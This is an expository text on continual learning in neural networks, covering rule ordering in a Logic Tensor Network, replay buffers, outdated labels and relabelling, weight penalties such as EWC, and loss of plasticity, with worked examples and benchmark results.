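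The system is a Logic Tensor Network, which combines neural networks with logical rules. Small networks estimate how true it is that an animal is a bird, is a penguin or can fly, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system uses these values to calculate how well each rule holds, and training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible overall.

When it trained on all the rules at once, the system reached a compromise. It rated "penguins are birds" 61.8% true and "penguins do not fly" 62.8% true. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. For one penguin, let b be the degree to which it counts as a bird and f the degree to which it can fly. By one common definition, the rules fail by these amounts:

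| Rule | Amount by which it fails |
|---|---|
| Penguins are birds | 1 − b |
| Birds fly | b × (1 − f) |
| Penguins do not fly | f |

Setting b = 1 and f = 0 satisfies the first and third rules but breaks the second completely. If training minimizes the worst failure, the best solution makes all three failures equal. Then f = 1 − b and b² = 1 − b, which gives b ≈ 0.618 and f ≈ 0.382. The penguin is 62% a bird and 62% flightless, very close to the values in the experiment. The real system balances eight rules over many animals, so this calculation is only a sketch, but it shows that more training would not resolve the conflict, because the middle values are already the best compromise.

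Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez compared this with three ways of dividing the rules into stages. "Task separation" first taught which animals are birds and penguins, including that penguins are birds. It then taught that birds fly and other animals do not, and finally that penguins do not fly. "Knowledge completion" was the same except that it moved "penguins are birds" to the second stage. The third version divided the rules at random. The later stages also included recall, in which the system trained again on a random selection of earlier rules.

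| How true the system rated each statement at the end | Normal birds are birds | Penguins are birds | Normal birds fly | Penguins do not fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules at once | 97.1% | 61.8% | 96.2% | 62.8% |
| Random stages | 97.7% | 67.1% | 90.5% | 79.7% |
| Knowledge completion | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| Task separation | 99.9% | 99.5% | 84.7% | 99.7% |

After the second stage of task separation, the system had inferred that penguins fly, rating "penguins do not fly" only 0.01% true. The third stage raised this rating to 99.7%, the highest of the methods compared. It also initially lowered the rating for "normal birds fly", because nothing the system had learned yet distinguished normal birds from penguins. Recall then restored most of that rating, but it ended at 84.7%, down from 99.9%. This was the lowest of the methods compared, including learning everything at once.

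Knowledge completion was less reliable. It averaged 78.7% for flightless penguins, with a standard deviation of 43.5 points, and in one run the system misclassified penguins as normal birds and inferred that they could fly. Some random divisions also worked well, including one in which the rule that penguins do not fly happened to come in the last stage.

The system had no instruction that the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds, so the outcome depended on the order in which it learned them. The latest rule probably prevailed because it was always in the training data, while older rules appeared only when recall selected them. A teacher could remove the contradiction, and with it the dependence on order, by rewriting the general rule as "birds that are not penguins fly". Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez object that someone would then have to list every exception, including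 ostriches.

Teaching in stages was less useful on a problem about friendship, smoking and cancer, which did not centre on an exception of this kind. With knowledge completion, the system satisfied some rules better, such as "smokers have cancer". But its overall score was highest when it learned the rules together, at 0.813, compared with 0.780 for task separation and 0.732 for knowledge completion.

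Ordering the lessons also worked poorly for a second exception. When Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez added a "super-penguin" that can fly, the system mostly failed to learn it. By then, the earlier rules available for recall included both "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", and nothing marked which rule should take precedence.

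## Replaying earlier examples, and what to do when their labels expire

The recall stages in the penguin experiment were a simple form of replay. Sequential training has no penalty for damaging old answers, and replay restores part of it. But replay also trains the network on whatever labels the stored examples carry, so someone has to update those labels when a concept changes.

### How replay works

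After each stage, a replay method selects some training examples and stores them with their labels. In the next stage, every batch combines stored examples with new ones. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, write the standard loss as

loss = α × (average loss on stored examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on new examples)

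where α is usually 1/2. A batch of 128 then contains 64 stored images and 64 new ones.

An even split still gives each new category more images than each old one. In the last of ten stages on CIFAR-100, the 64 stored images cover 90 old categories, or about 0.7 images each, while the 64 new images cover ten categories, or 6.4 each. But each stored image appears more often than each new one, 2.5 times as often if the memory holds 2,000 images and the new stage has 5,000. Zhou and colleagues warn that this repetition can cause overfitting, in which the network fits the few stored images too closely and does worse on other images from the same categories.

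Replay methods commonly store the same number of randomly chosen images from each category. This works when the method can sort through its memory at the end of each stage. If examples arrive in a continuous stream, it can use reservoir sampling instead. *Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (2026), a paper on vehicle routing, describes the procedure. The method stores every example until the buffer's B places are full. After that, the nth example replaces a random stored one with probability B/n. With 100 places, the 200th example has a 50% chance of being stored, and the 10,000th has a 1% chance.

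This gives early and late examples the same chance. Suppose each of the first n examples is in the buffer with probability B/n. The next example enters with probability B/(n + 1), and if it does, it removes any particular stored example with probability 1/B. A stored example therefore survives with probability 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1), and its overall chance becomes

B/n × n/(n + 1) = B/(n + 1)

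which is also the new example's chance.

Reservoir sampling gives every example the same chance of being stored, so a category that makes up 1% of the stream gets about 1% of the buffer. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) adds an information-based criterion to the reservoir and reports that this makes it more robust to imbalanced data. The review *Online Continual Learning* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, the ring buffer, which overwrites the oldest example whenever a new one arrives. This removes outdated labels sooner than a reservoir would, but early categories are also lost sooner.

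### Exemplars, stored outputs and generated examples

iCaRL selects its stored images, called exemplars, by a procedure known as herding. It computes the average of a category's features, then adds one image at a time, keeping the average of the selected images as close as possible to the category's. Suppose four images have a single feature with the values 0, 2, 4 and 10, which average 4. Herding picks 4 first and 2 second. Its third choice is 10, because 4, 2 and 10 average 5.3, which is closer to 4 than the average of 4, 2 and 0. The exemplars are therefore not simply the images nearest the average.

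iCaRL also penalizes deviations from the previous network's outputs, as LwF does, so it needs a copy of that network during training. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with each category's average, which avoids the output layer's bias towards recent categories. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one copy of the network took up as much memory as 603 CIFAR images.

DER++ stores the network's raw output scores along with each image and its label. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses this version of its loss:

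loss = loss on new batch + 0.5 × (mean squared difference between current and stored scores) + 0.5 × loss on stored labels

With 100 categories, the scores add about 400 bytes to a 3,072-byte image. They contain information that the label lacks, such as how much a picture of a wolf resembles a dog. This may help when the buffer is very small. If the 100 categories are equally common, a reservoir of 200 images has about a 13% chance of containing none from a given category. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, found that small reservoirs weakened ordinary replay but not DER++. The paper conjectures that DER++ can recover information about a missing category from the scores stored with other images.

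Generative replay trains a second network to produce imitations of the old examples, so developers don't have to store the originals. They do have to train and store the generator, which can itself forget. According to Zhou and colleagues, generative replay works well on simple datasets but fails on complex images. Some methods generate features instead of images, which is easier. Others use pretrained diffusion models, a recent kind of image generator. These produce better images, but they have learned from outside data, so comparing them with methods that have none is unfair.

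### How much replay helps

Zhou and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-100, giving replay and iCaRL a memory of 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Ten stages | Twenty stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stage by stage | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| EWC | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| LwF | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Replay | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| iCaRL | 49.5% | 45.1% |

Doubling the number of stages roughly halved the scores of the methods without a memory, but replay lost only 2.3 points and iCaRL 4.4. Over ten stages, increasing the memory to 7,431 images raised replay's score to 55.6% and iCaRL's to 58.5%. This reduced iCaRL's lead from 8.5 points to 2.9, so its additional techniques help most when the memory is small.

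### Why replay protects some categories better than others

These averages hide large differences between categories. Tamajo and colleagues examined 1,200 training stages from many sequences of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. They stored 8%, 20% or 40% of the images in every category and measured forgetting as the share of its initial accuracy that a category lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of one quarter.

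Although every category had the same share of the memory, the most forgotten category lost on average 59 to 62 percentage points more than the least forgotten one on CIFAR-100, and 70 to 71 points more on Tiny ImageNet. Outliers alone don't explain the gap, since the more forgotten half of the categories lost 25 to 28 points more than the other half.

To explain the differences, they compared gradients. A category's stored images produce a somewhat different gradient from its full training set. If g is the full gradient and b the difference, the interference is

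interference = −(b · g) / (length of g)

Suppose the full data give the gradient (1, 0) and the stored images give (0.6, 0.5). Then b is (−0.4, 0.5) and the interference is 0.4. The stored images push the weights only 60% as hard in the direction that helps the category, and they also push them at right angles to it.

Tamajo and colleagues added up the interference from each of three sources over each training stage, using only the last layer to limit computation. They then used rank correlation to measure how well each total predicted which categories the network would forget most, with 1 meaning a perfect prediction.

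| Source of interference | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The category's own stored images | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| New categories | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Stored images of other old categories | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

New categories also seem to affect how well stored images preserve the old ones. When the researchers repeated a stage with different new categories but the same stored images, starting weights and random seed, an old category's stored images tended to interfere with it more in the runs where the new categories did too. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. When filling the memory, it may therefore be impossible to tell which categories will need extra images later. It is also hard to use the interference measure to correct the problem, because calculating it requires the full original data, which replay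 normally does without.

### What happens when stored labels are out of date

An expired label creates a more extreme mismatch, because the stored example now pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Suppose a batch contains eight similar pickups. Four are new and have the label "truck", while four come from the memory and still have the label "car". If the network gives "truck" a probability of p and "car" the rest, each new pickup pushes the "truck" score up by 1 − p, and each stored one pushes it down by p:

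net push = 4(1 − p) − 4p = 4 − 8p

At p = 0.1, the net push is 3.2 upwards, so the network learns quickly at first. At p = 0.5, the upward and downward pushes cancel and learning stops. p settles at the share of examples labelled "truck", as with the pooled pictures of pickups.

Stale labels can also undo a correction later. During the stage that teaches the new boundary, most pickups in each batch may be new examples labelled "truck", so the network learns to answer "truck". If the next stage has no new pickups, the network trains only on those in memory. If 30 of these are labelled "car" and 10 "truck", replay pulls the predicted probability of "truck" back towards 0.25.

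Some replay variants preserve the old labelling even after the stored labels are corrected. In DER++, the stored scores are still highest for "car", so they need to be deleted or recomputed. iCaRL's copy of the previous network also still outputs the old label. A generator trained to draw cars when pickups counted as cars will keep including pickups among the cars it draws.

In their simulation of a user's changing tastes, Korycki and Krawczyk measured the damage by dividing each method's accuracy by that of a network retrained offline after every change. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

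| Relative accuracy | Labels stay the same | Some labels reverse |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Memory that keeps the earliest images | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Memory that favours the newest images | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Memory organized in clusters | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Clusters that can change their labels | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When labels reversed, keeping the earliest images was slightly worse than no replay. The same happened on a dataset of house numbers, but on the other three datasets keeping the earliest images still helped. Favouring new images helped the network adapt, but it then forgot older categories.

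### Dropping, tracking and relabelling old examples

The simplest fix is to drop the outdated examples. But if the camera's owners cannot tell which of their stored "cars" are pickups, they have to drop all the car examples, including those that protect against forgetting hatchbacks. Lamaakal and colleagues likewise conclude from their EvoShift-Bench experiments that a system must identify which knowledge is still valid before it can preserve it.

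Korycki and Krawczyk's method, the Reactive Subspace Buffer, tries to find outdated examples without an announcement. It groups stored images into clusters of similar ones and records the labels of recent arrivals in each cluster. If a different label becomes dominant, the whole cluster switches to it and updates its contents from the recent arrivals. If two labels are nearly as common as each other, the cluster splits. The method also replays less from mixed clusters. If c₁ and c₂ are the counts of the two most common labels, it attempts to draw an example from the cluster with probability

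tanh(4 × (c₁ − c₂) / (c₁ + c₂))

This is almost 100% for a cluster with 90 recent "likes" and 10 "dislikes", but only 38% for one with 55 and 45.

In the experiments, entire image categories changed from "like" to "dislike", which suits a method that relabels clusters. The method could miss a smaller revision, because a cluster with two labels splits only when the less common label makes up more than 40% of its recent examples. If pickups make up an eighth of a "car" cluster, relabelling them neither switches the cluster's label nor splits it, unless they form a cluster of their own.

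*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) also combines drift detection with updates to the replay memory. Most of its tests transform the images, and one uses photographs whose content drifts naturally over time. The tests therefore measure how well the memory keeps up with changes in appearance, which are easier to detect from the images than changes of label.

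People can also relabel the old examples by hand. Lin and colleagues conclude that labelling new images is a better use of annotators' time, provided that training uses the relationship between old and new labels. Their comparison assumes that labelling an old image costs as much as labelling a new one, and it ignores the cost of collecting new images. The cost comparison is very different if a computer can relabel the old images.

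### Relabelling from a change in the rule

Lamaakal's provenance-guided method is for concepts defined by an explicit rule, such as a bank's definition of a suspicious payment. The bank may still need a trained model, because applying the rule can require slow database searches or manual checks that are unavailable when a payment arrives. The model approximates the rule from the information available at that moment. When the rule changes, the method updates the model in four steps.

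First, the method represents the old and new versions of the rule as graphs of conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, and lists the differences between them. For example, if a bank treats a payment as suspicious when it exceeds 5,000 or is foreign, and then lowers the threshold to 3,000, the only difference is the threshold.

Second, the method looks for records whose label could change. It uses their provenance, a record of which conditions and data produced each label.

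| Payment | Old label | New label | Does it need rechecking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000, domestic | Suspicious | Suspicious | No, it exceeds both thresholds |
| 4,000, domestic | Not suspicious | Suspicious | Yes |
| 4,000, foreign | Suspicious | Suspicious | No, being foreign is enough |
| 2,000, domestic | Not suspicious | Not suspicious | No, it is below both thresholds |

The foreign payment of 4,000 shows how provenance helps. Its result for the threshold condition changes, but the other input to the OR is still true, so the outcome cannot change. An unchanged false input to an AND likewise fixes its output. Lamaakal proves that a label stays the same if every path from a changed condition to the final result passes through an OR or AND whose output is fixed in this way. The method rechecks any record for which it cannot establish this, so it finds every label that changes if the provenance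 is complete and a computer can run the rules.

Third, the method applies the new rule to the remaining candidates and relabels those whose answer has changed. Cases it cannot decide automatically go to human annotators, starting with the most uncertain and most representative.

Fourth, it repairs the existing model with the loss

loss = loss on relabelled records + λ × loss on a sample of unchanged records

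The second term replays earlier examples whose labels the method has checked against the new rule. Results were best when λ was between about 0.5 and 1 and the sample was 2–5% of the records the method had certified as unchanged. The repair damaged other answers without the second term, and the model adapted too little when λ was 4.

### Results on RuleShift-Bench

Lamaakal tested the method on RuleShift-Bench, which contains 6.4 million simulated mobile payments, 2.5 million network connections, about 300,000 census records and 169,000 scientific papers linked by citations. The revisions move thresholds, add or remove conditions, swap AND and OR, or change conditions that depend on links between records. The table shows averages over these revisions. Replay combined the revised data with a memory of 5% of the original training records.

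| Method | Accuracy | Affected records found | Records reprocessed | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Train on the most recent 20% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 389 s |
| Replay | 89.2% | 74.6% | 17.5% | 325 s |
| Recheck the most uncertain records | 90.1% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 226 s |
| Provenance-guided repair | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

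Provenance-guided repair came within half a percentage point of full retraining in less than a fifth of the time. Two separate steps account for the saving. Choosing records by provenance and then retraining the model in full took 515 seconds, and repairing the existing model instead cut this to 179. (The times reported for the individual datasets average 894 and 120 seconds, which does not match the table, but they also show a large saving.)

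The method found 94.6% of the affected records, although the theorem guarantees that it finds all of them. When Lamaakal removed the test that certifies records as unchanged, the share found rose to 98.4%, and the share of records reprocessed rose from 14.7% to 38.9%. The test must have excluded some affected records, because excluding only unchanged ones could not have lowered the share found. This is consistent with the theorem if the provenance is incomplete or approximate, but then the guarantee does not apply.

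The benchmark also tests reversions to an earlier rule. In one sequence, the rule changed twice and then went back to the original. The method stores each version of the rule with its provenance and the model's weights, so it can start from those weights if that version returns.

| Method | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after the return | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.4% | 84.8% | 998 s |
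| Replay | 91.2% | 88.7% | 315 s |
| Provenance-guided repair with stored versions | 91.5% | 90.6% | 146 s |

The 6.6-point drop for full retraining is odd, because a model trained from scratch on the same records with the same rule should score about as well the second time. That makes the drop weak evidence for the value of stored versions, and the comparison with replay is more informative. Over a longer sequence of twelve revisions with repeated returns, updates took about 30 minutes in total with stored versions, 62 with replay and 202 with full retraining.

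### What relabelling requires

Most importantly, the provenance-guided method needs an explicit rule. "Pickups are now trucks" can serve as one only if the camera's owners stored the body type of every vehicle, rather than just "car". The update takes more work when some cases require human judgement. When the rule could not settle 80% of the candidates, the method scored 82.5% on Macro-F1, which weights every category equally, with four human labels and 88.4% with 64.

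Much of the speed advantage also disappears when a revision is broad. Lamaakal found that updates were more than eight times as fast as full retraining when 5% of the records changed and the records had few links between them. When 90% changed, updating saved little time. If provenance is missing, the method must either recheck many more records or overlook some. With only 40% of the provenance available, an approximate version found about 83% of the affected records.

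After twelve revisions, the provenance and stored versions took up about 10% as much space as the training data. The method must also store all the historical records, so it suits an organization that already keeps them, but not the usual class-incremental setting, where most old data are gone.

Privacy concerns can rule out storing even a few images, for example if they show faces. Zhou and colleagues describe methods that store features instead, which also saves space. But an annotator cannot tell from a list of feature values whether a car was a pickup, so relabelling becomes much harder. Once the original images are gone, the owners can relabel only what they stored. If they kept 20 examples of cars and one in eight was a pickup, they have two or three old examples of pickups for teaching the new boundary.

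## Penalising or restricting changes to the weights

A developer who has no old images can still limit how far new training changes the network. Some methods penalise changes to the weights or outputs, and others remove the part of each update that would disrupt earlier learning. All of them preserve old answers, including any that are no longer correct.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They compare it to a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more. After task A, training on task B minimizes

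loss = loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (w − w_A)²

Here w_A is the weight's value at the end of task A, so w − w_A is how far it has moved. A move in either direction adds to the loss, and doubling the move quadruples the penalty. F is the weight's importance for task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

In the two-weight network from earlier, the old example (input (1, 0), target 1) depends only on w₁, so the importance is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With λ = 1, training on the new example (input (1, 1), target 0) minimizes

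½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), so the network learns the new answer and keeps the old one. If both weights had an importance of 1, the minimum would be at about (0.67, −0.33). The old output would then be 0.67 instead of 1, and the new one 0.33 instead of 0.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast on handwritten digits, where each task applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. When changes to all weights were penalised equally, the network forgot less than under ordinary training but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it forgot less and also learned the second task. They also trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in turn, with each game contributing at most one point to the total score. Under ordinary training the total never rose above one, while the network with EWC learned to play several games. But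 the system combined EWC with replay of recent experience from each game and a few weights specific to each game, and it returned to the same games several times.

The penalty comes from a Bayesian argument. Training can be seen as a search for the most probable weights given the data, with the loss as the negative logarithm of the data's probability. If the data from tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

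log P(weights given A and B) = log P(B given weights) + log P(weights given A) + constant

The term log P(B given weights) is the negative of the loss on B, so the old data matter only through P(weights given A). Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, which is narrower for more important weights. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, which serves as the penalty.

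EWC therefore approximates joint training without needing the old data. It should work well if some weights near the old ones suit both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this likely because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well.

### Measuring a weight's importance

The importance F is a quantity called the Fisher information. For each weight it is

F = average over old inputs x of [sum over labels y of P(y given x) × (slope of log P(y given x))²]

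F is calculated from the network's own probabilities, without using the correct label, so it measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to the weight. Near a minimum of the loss, F also equals the curvature, and computing it requires only slopes.

Suppose a single weight sets the network's preference for "car" over "truck", and the network assigns "car" a probability of 0.9 when shown a picture of a car. The slope of log P is 0.1 for "car" and −0.9 for "truck", so F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Many implementations save time by using only the slope for the correct label, a shortcut called the empirical Fisher, which gives 0.1² = 0.01.

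van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several versions on CIFAR-10 in five stages, with the stage known at test time. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact one. Computing the exact version on only 500 old images per stage still gave 84.6%.

Popular software libraries use an even rougher shortcut, which adds up the slopes in a batch before squaring them. Slopes of 1 and −1 then cancel to zero, whereas squaring them first would give 1 for each. On handwritten digits, van de Ven found that this version reached the same accuracy as the exact one but needed a λ orders of magnitude larger, so a value of λ from one paper may not work in another that uses a different version.

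The shortcuts also work poorly when the network is confident. If the probability of "car" rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical importance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so EWC gives the least protection to the pictures the network classifies most confidently. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) fixes this with EWC-DR, which reverses the sign of all the network's scores while measuring importance. The probability of 0.99 then becomes 0.01, and the importance rises to 0.99², or about 0.98.

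Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to what the penalty preserves. If g is the gradient of one old example's loss and δ is the total change in the weights, g · δ is roughly the change in that example's loss. Before EWC simplifies it to one number per weight, the empirical Fisher penalises the average of (g · δ)². A well-learned example has a tiny gradient, so it contributes little to the penalty, even though later training can still make the network forget it. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its error signal, so that both 0.01 and 0.0001 in the car example become 1. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, this raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

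### Learning without forgetting

The same output can come from many different weights, so it may be better to hold the outputs steady and let the weights move. Learning without forgetting (LwF) does this with a copy of the network from before the new task:

loss = loss on the new labels + λ × (difference between the old and current networks' output probabilities)

The method compares the two networks on a set of inputs called anchor points. LwF uses the new task's images. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues explain that this tends to work when old and new inputs have a similar structure, as different sets of photographs do, but nothing guarantees that new images are suitable anchors for old tasks. Even random patterns can work reasonably well for simple problems.

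Van de Ven and colleagues see such methods as a form of replay in which the old network supplies the answers. This has an awkward effect when a concept changes, because most of the images in that lesson may be the ones with a new label. Suppose the old network gives a pickup a probability of 0.95 for "car" and 0.05 for "truck", and its label is now "truck". If the difference in outputs is measured by cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the total is lowest when

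P(truck) = (1 + 0.05λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 this is 0.525, so the network's answer only just changes. With λ = 2 it is 0.37, and the answer is still "car". The owners could switch off the output penalty for pickups, but they would then need other images as anchors to protect everything else the network has learned.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and changes the update. If o is the direction in the weights that changes an old output fastest, and g is the new gradient, the method uses

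projected g = g − (g · o) / (o · o) × o

In the two-weight network, o is (1, 0) and the new example's gradient is (1, 1). Subtracting the part along o leaves (0, 1), so training changes only w₂ and again reaches (1, −1).

Projection can also preserve combinations of weights, which EWC cannot because it stores only one importance number per weight. If the old input had been (1, 1), raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount would leave the old output unchanged. Projection allows this change, but EWC would penalise it for both weights.

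GEM and its faster variant A-GEM are less strict. They store old examples and alter an update only when it would increase the loss on them. The stored examples therefore only constrain updates, whereas replay trains the network on them. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, van de Ven and colleagues measured 20.4% accuracy for A-GEM and 37.6% for plain replay, with the same number of stored images.

### Results on class-incremental tests

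Liu and Chang tested several weight penalties on CIFAR-100, without storing any old images. Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates a weight's importance from how much its changes reduced the loss during training. Memory aware synapses (MAS) estimates it from how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the weight. Online EWC lets old importance estimates decay over time.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Ten stages of ten categories | 50 categories, then ten stages of five |
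|---|---|---|
| SI | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| EWC | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Online EWC | 17.5% | 26.4% |
| MAS | 23.4% | 29.1% |
| EWC-DR | 29.4% | 44.9% |

A network that recognized only the last ten categories would score at most 10% in the first column, so standard EWC achieved almost nothing there. EWC-DR scored nearly three times as high. Much of EWC's failure in this test therefore came from poor estimates of importance, and researchers who used EWC as a baseline may have made penalties look worse than they are.

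Better estimates do not remove task confusion, which arises because categories from different stages never appear together in training. In *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) argue that penalties cannot teach a network to distinguish such categories. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their results.

EWC-DR's 29.4% would be impossible if the network never chose correctly between stages, so "cannot" is too strong. But the pattern of its scores fits the argument. Its final accuracy fell from 46.9% with 5 equal stages to 29.4% with 10 and 18.0% with 20, while the share of category pairs that appear together in training fell from 19% to 9% to 4%. When the network learned 50 categories together at the start, the share was 27% and accuracy was 44.9%.

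Gradient projection has the same difficulty. Liu and Chang tested two projection methods in the setting that starts with 50 categories. Averaged over all stages, accuracy was 37.8% for GPM and 12.7% for Adam-NSCL, compared with 27.0% for EWC and 60.9% for EWC-DR. iCaRL, which stored 20 images per old category, reached 54.2% in its better version. These averages include the first stages, before much forgetting can occur, so they cannot be compared with the final accuracies in the table.

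### A revision with one weight

Now suppose that a network has a single weight w, and that its output is simply w. The old correct value was 1 and the new one is 0. If the penalty has a strength of 4 (λ times F), training minimizes

½w² + ½ × 4 × (w − 1)²

The slope of this expression is w + 4(w − 1), which is zero at w = 0.8. Training moves the output only a fifth of the way to the correct value and then stops. The total loss is 0.40 at 0.8 and 2 at the correct value, so more training on the same loss cannot bring the output any closer.

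With a penalty of strength s, the weight settles at s / (1 + s).

| Strength of the penalty | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 |

If outputs above 0.5 count as the old answer, the network gives up that answer only when the strength is below 1.

The penalty in this example is exactly the loss on four old examples with the target 1, so the result is the same as joint training on four outdated labels and one current one. This follows from the Bayesian argument, where the goal is to find weights that fit both sets of data. EWC treats the contradictory labels as evidence from two tasks, and because no weight here can fit both, the result is a compromise.

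Gradient projection does even worse. The new gradient points along the only direction that changes the old output, so the method removes the whole gradient and the weight stays at 1.

A milder form of this conflict appears whenever two tasks differ enough. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) concludes that when a penalised learner is trained on two dissimilar tasks, nothing reduces both its forgetting and its failure to learn the new task. In a revision, the network should forget the old answer for the affected inputs, so those inputs involve no trade-off. The difficulty is preserving its answers for unaffected inputs that depend on the same weights.

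### Releasing the penalty selectively

The obvious remedy is to relax the penalty only where the old answer has changed. This can work in a small example. Suppose the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a score for "car", and the input is (1, 0) for a hatchback and (1, 1) for a pickup. Under the old rule, both have a target of 1, and the weights (1, 0) fit them. The new rule changes the pickup's target to 0.

The hatchback contributes an importance of 1 to w₁ and 0 to w₂, while the pickup contributes 1 to each. The totals are 2 and 1, so with λ = 1 EWC minimizes

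½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½[2(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²]

The minimum is at (0.8, −0.4). The pickup's score falls only to 0.4, and the hatchback's score drops to 0.8 when it should have stayed at 1. If the owners leave out the pickup's contribution, the importance is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Training then reaches (1, −1), which gives the correct score for both vehicles.

To do this, the owners have to know which old examples the revision affects and what each contributed. They cannot work that out from the totals of 2 and 1. Storing separate importance values for each category would not be enough either, because the hatchback and the pickup both belonged to "car". The owners would have to keep old images to recompute the importance, or have stored it separately for pickups before anyone knew that pickups would matter.

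Importance values alone cannot identify the outdated answers. The exact Fisher information uses the network's own probabilities, so a pickup that the network confidently calls a car contributes the same amount whether that answer is true or false. The empirical Fisher uses labels, but correcting them before measuring importance would greatly strengthen the protection of the weights that need to change. If the network gives a pickup a probability of 0.99 for "car", the pickup contributes 0.0001 under its old label and 0.98 under the label "truck". Wiest reports a related effect, in which corrupted examples with high losses dominate EWC's importance values.

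Online EWC lets all importance decay, so it doesn't have to identify which importance to reduce. If importance halves at every stage, a strength of 4 drops to 0.5 after three stages, and the single weight can then settle at 0.33. But the protection for what the network has learned about pedestrians decays just as fast. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a method should instead keep the network's answers more stable for some inputs than for others, even among inputs it has seen before.

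Reducing the learning rate for important weights slows learning but, unlike a penalty, does not change the values the weights converge to. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, the single weight shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below 0.5 after seven steps. Such a method may delay a revision, but it does not prevent one if training goes on long enough.

### Networks that stop learning

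Even without a penalty, a network can fail to learn a revision, because long training can cause loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a version of the CIFAR-100 test. The network started with five categories and got five more at a time, but unlike in the usual test, it always trained on the data of all the categories so far. Each of the 20 stages lasted 200 passes over the data and began with the learning rate reset to its initial value.

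This test compares a network that has been through many stages with a fresh one trained on the same categories. If the older network does worse, its training history has made it a poorer learner. The test does not measure catastrophic forgetting, because the old images stayed in the training data.

One cause is the build-up of dead units. Many networks use hidden units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, its output and the gradients for its incoming weights are always zero, so gradient steps no longer change those weights. According to Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta, as many as 90% of a network's units can die during prolonged continual learning.

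Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, relies on the fact that a new network learns well from random starting weights. Ordinary training sets random weights only once. Continual backpropagation takes the same gradient steps, but it also ranks the units by usefulness and gives the least useful ones new random weights (University of Alberta, 2024). The reset leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Amii reports that networks trained this way keep learning for much longer, in some cases seemingly without limit.

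A simple measure of a unit's usefulness is the typical size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1 scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a dead unit scores 0. Replacing a unit with a score near zero barely changes the network's current answers if the new outgoing weights start at zero. The new unit also scores 0 at first, so it needs protection from being replaced until it has had time to learn.

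The score measures only a unit's current usefulness. If the road camera trains for a long time on nothing but trucks, a unit that responds only to pedestrians will be inactive and score close to zero. Resetting it frees capacity for the new lesson but destroys a pedestrian detector the network still needs.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, has since proposed a broader design called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts by checking how well it learns. In principle, this could slow changes to weights that hold lasting knowledge and speed up changes to the others.

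### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

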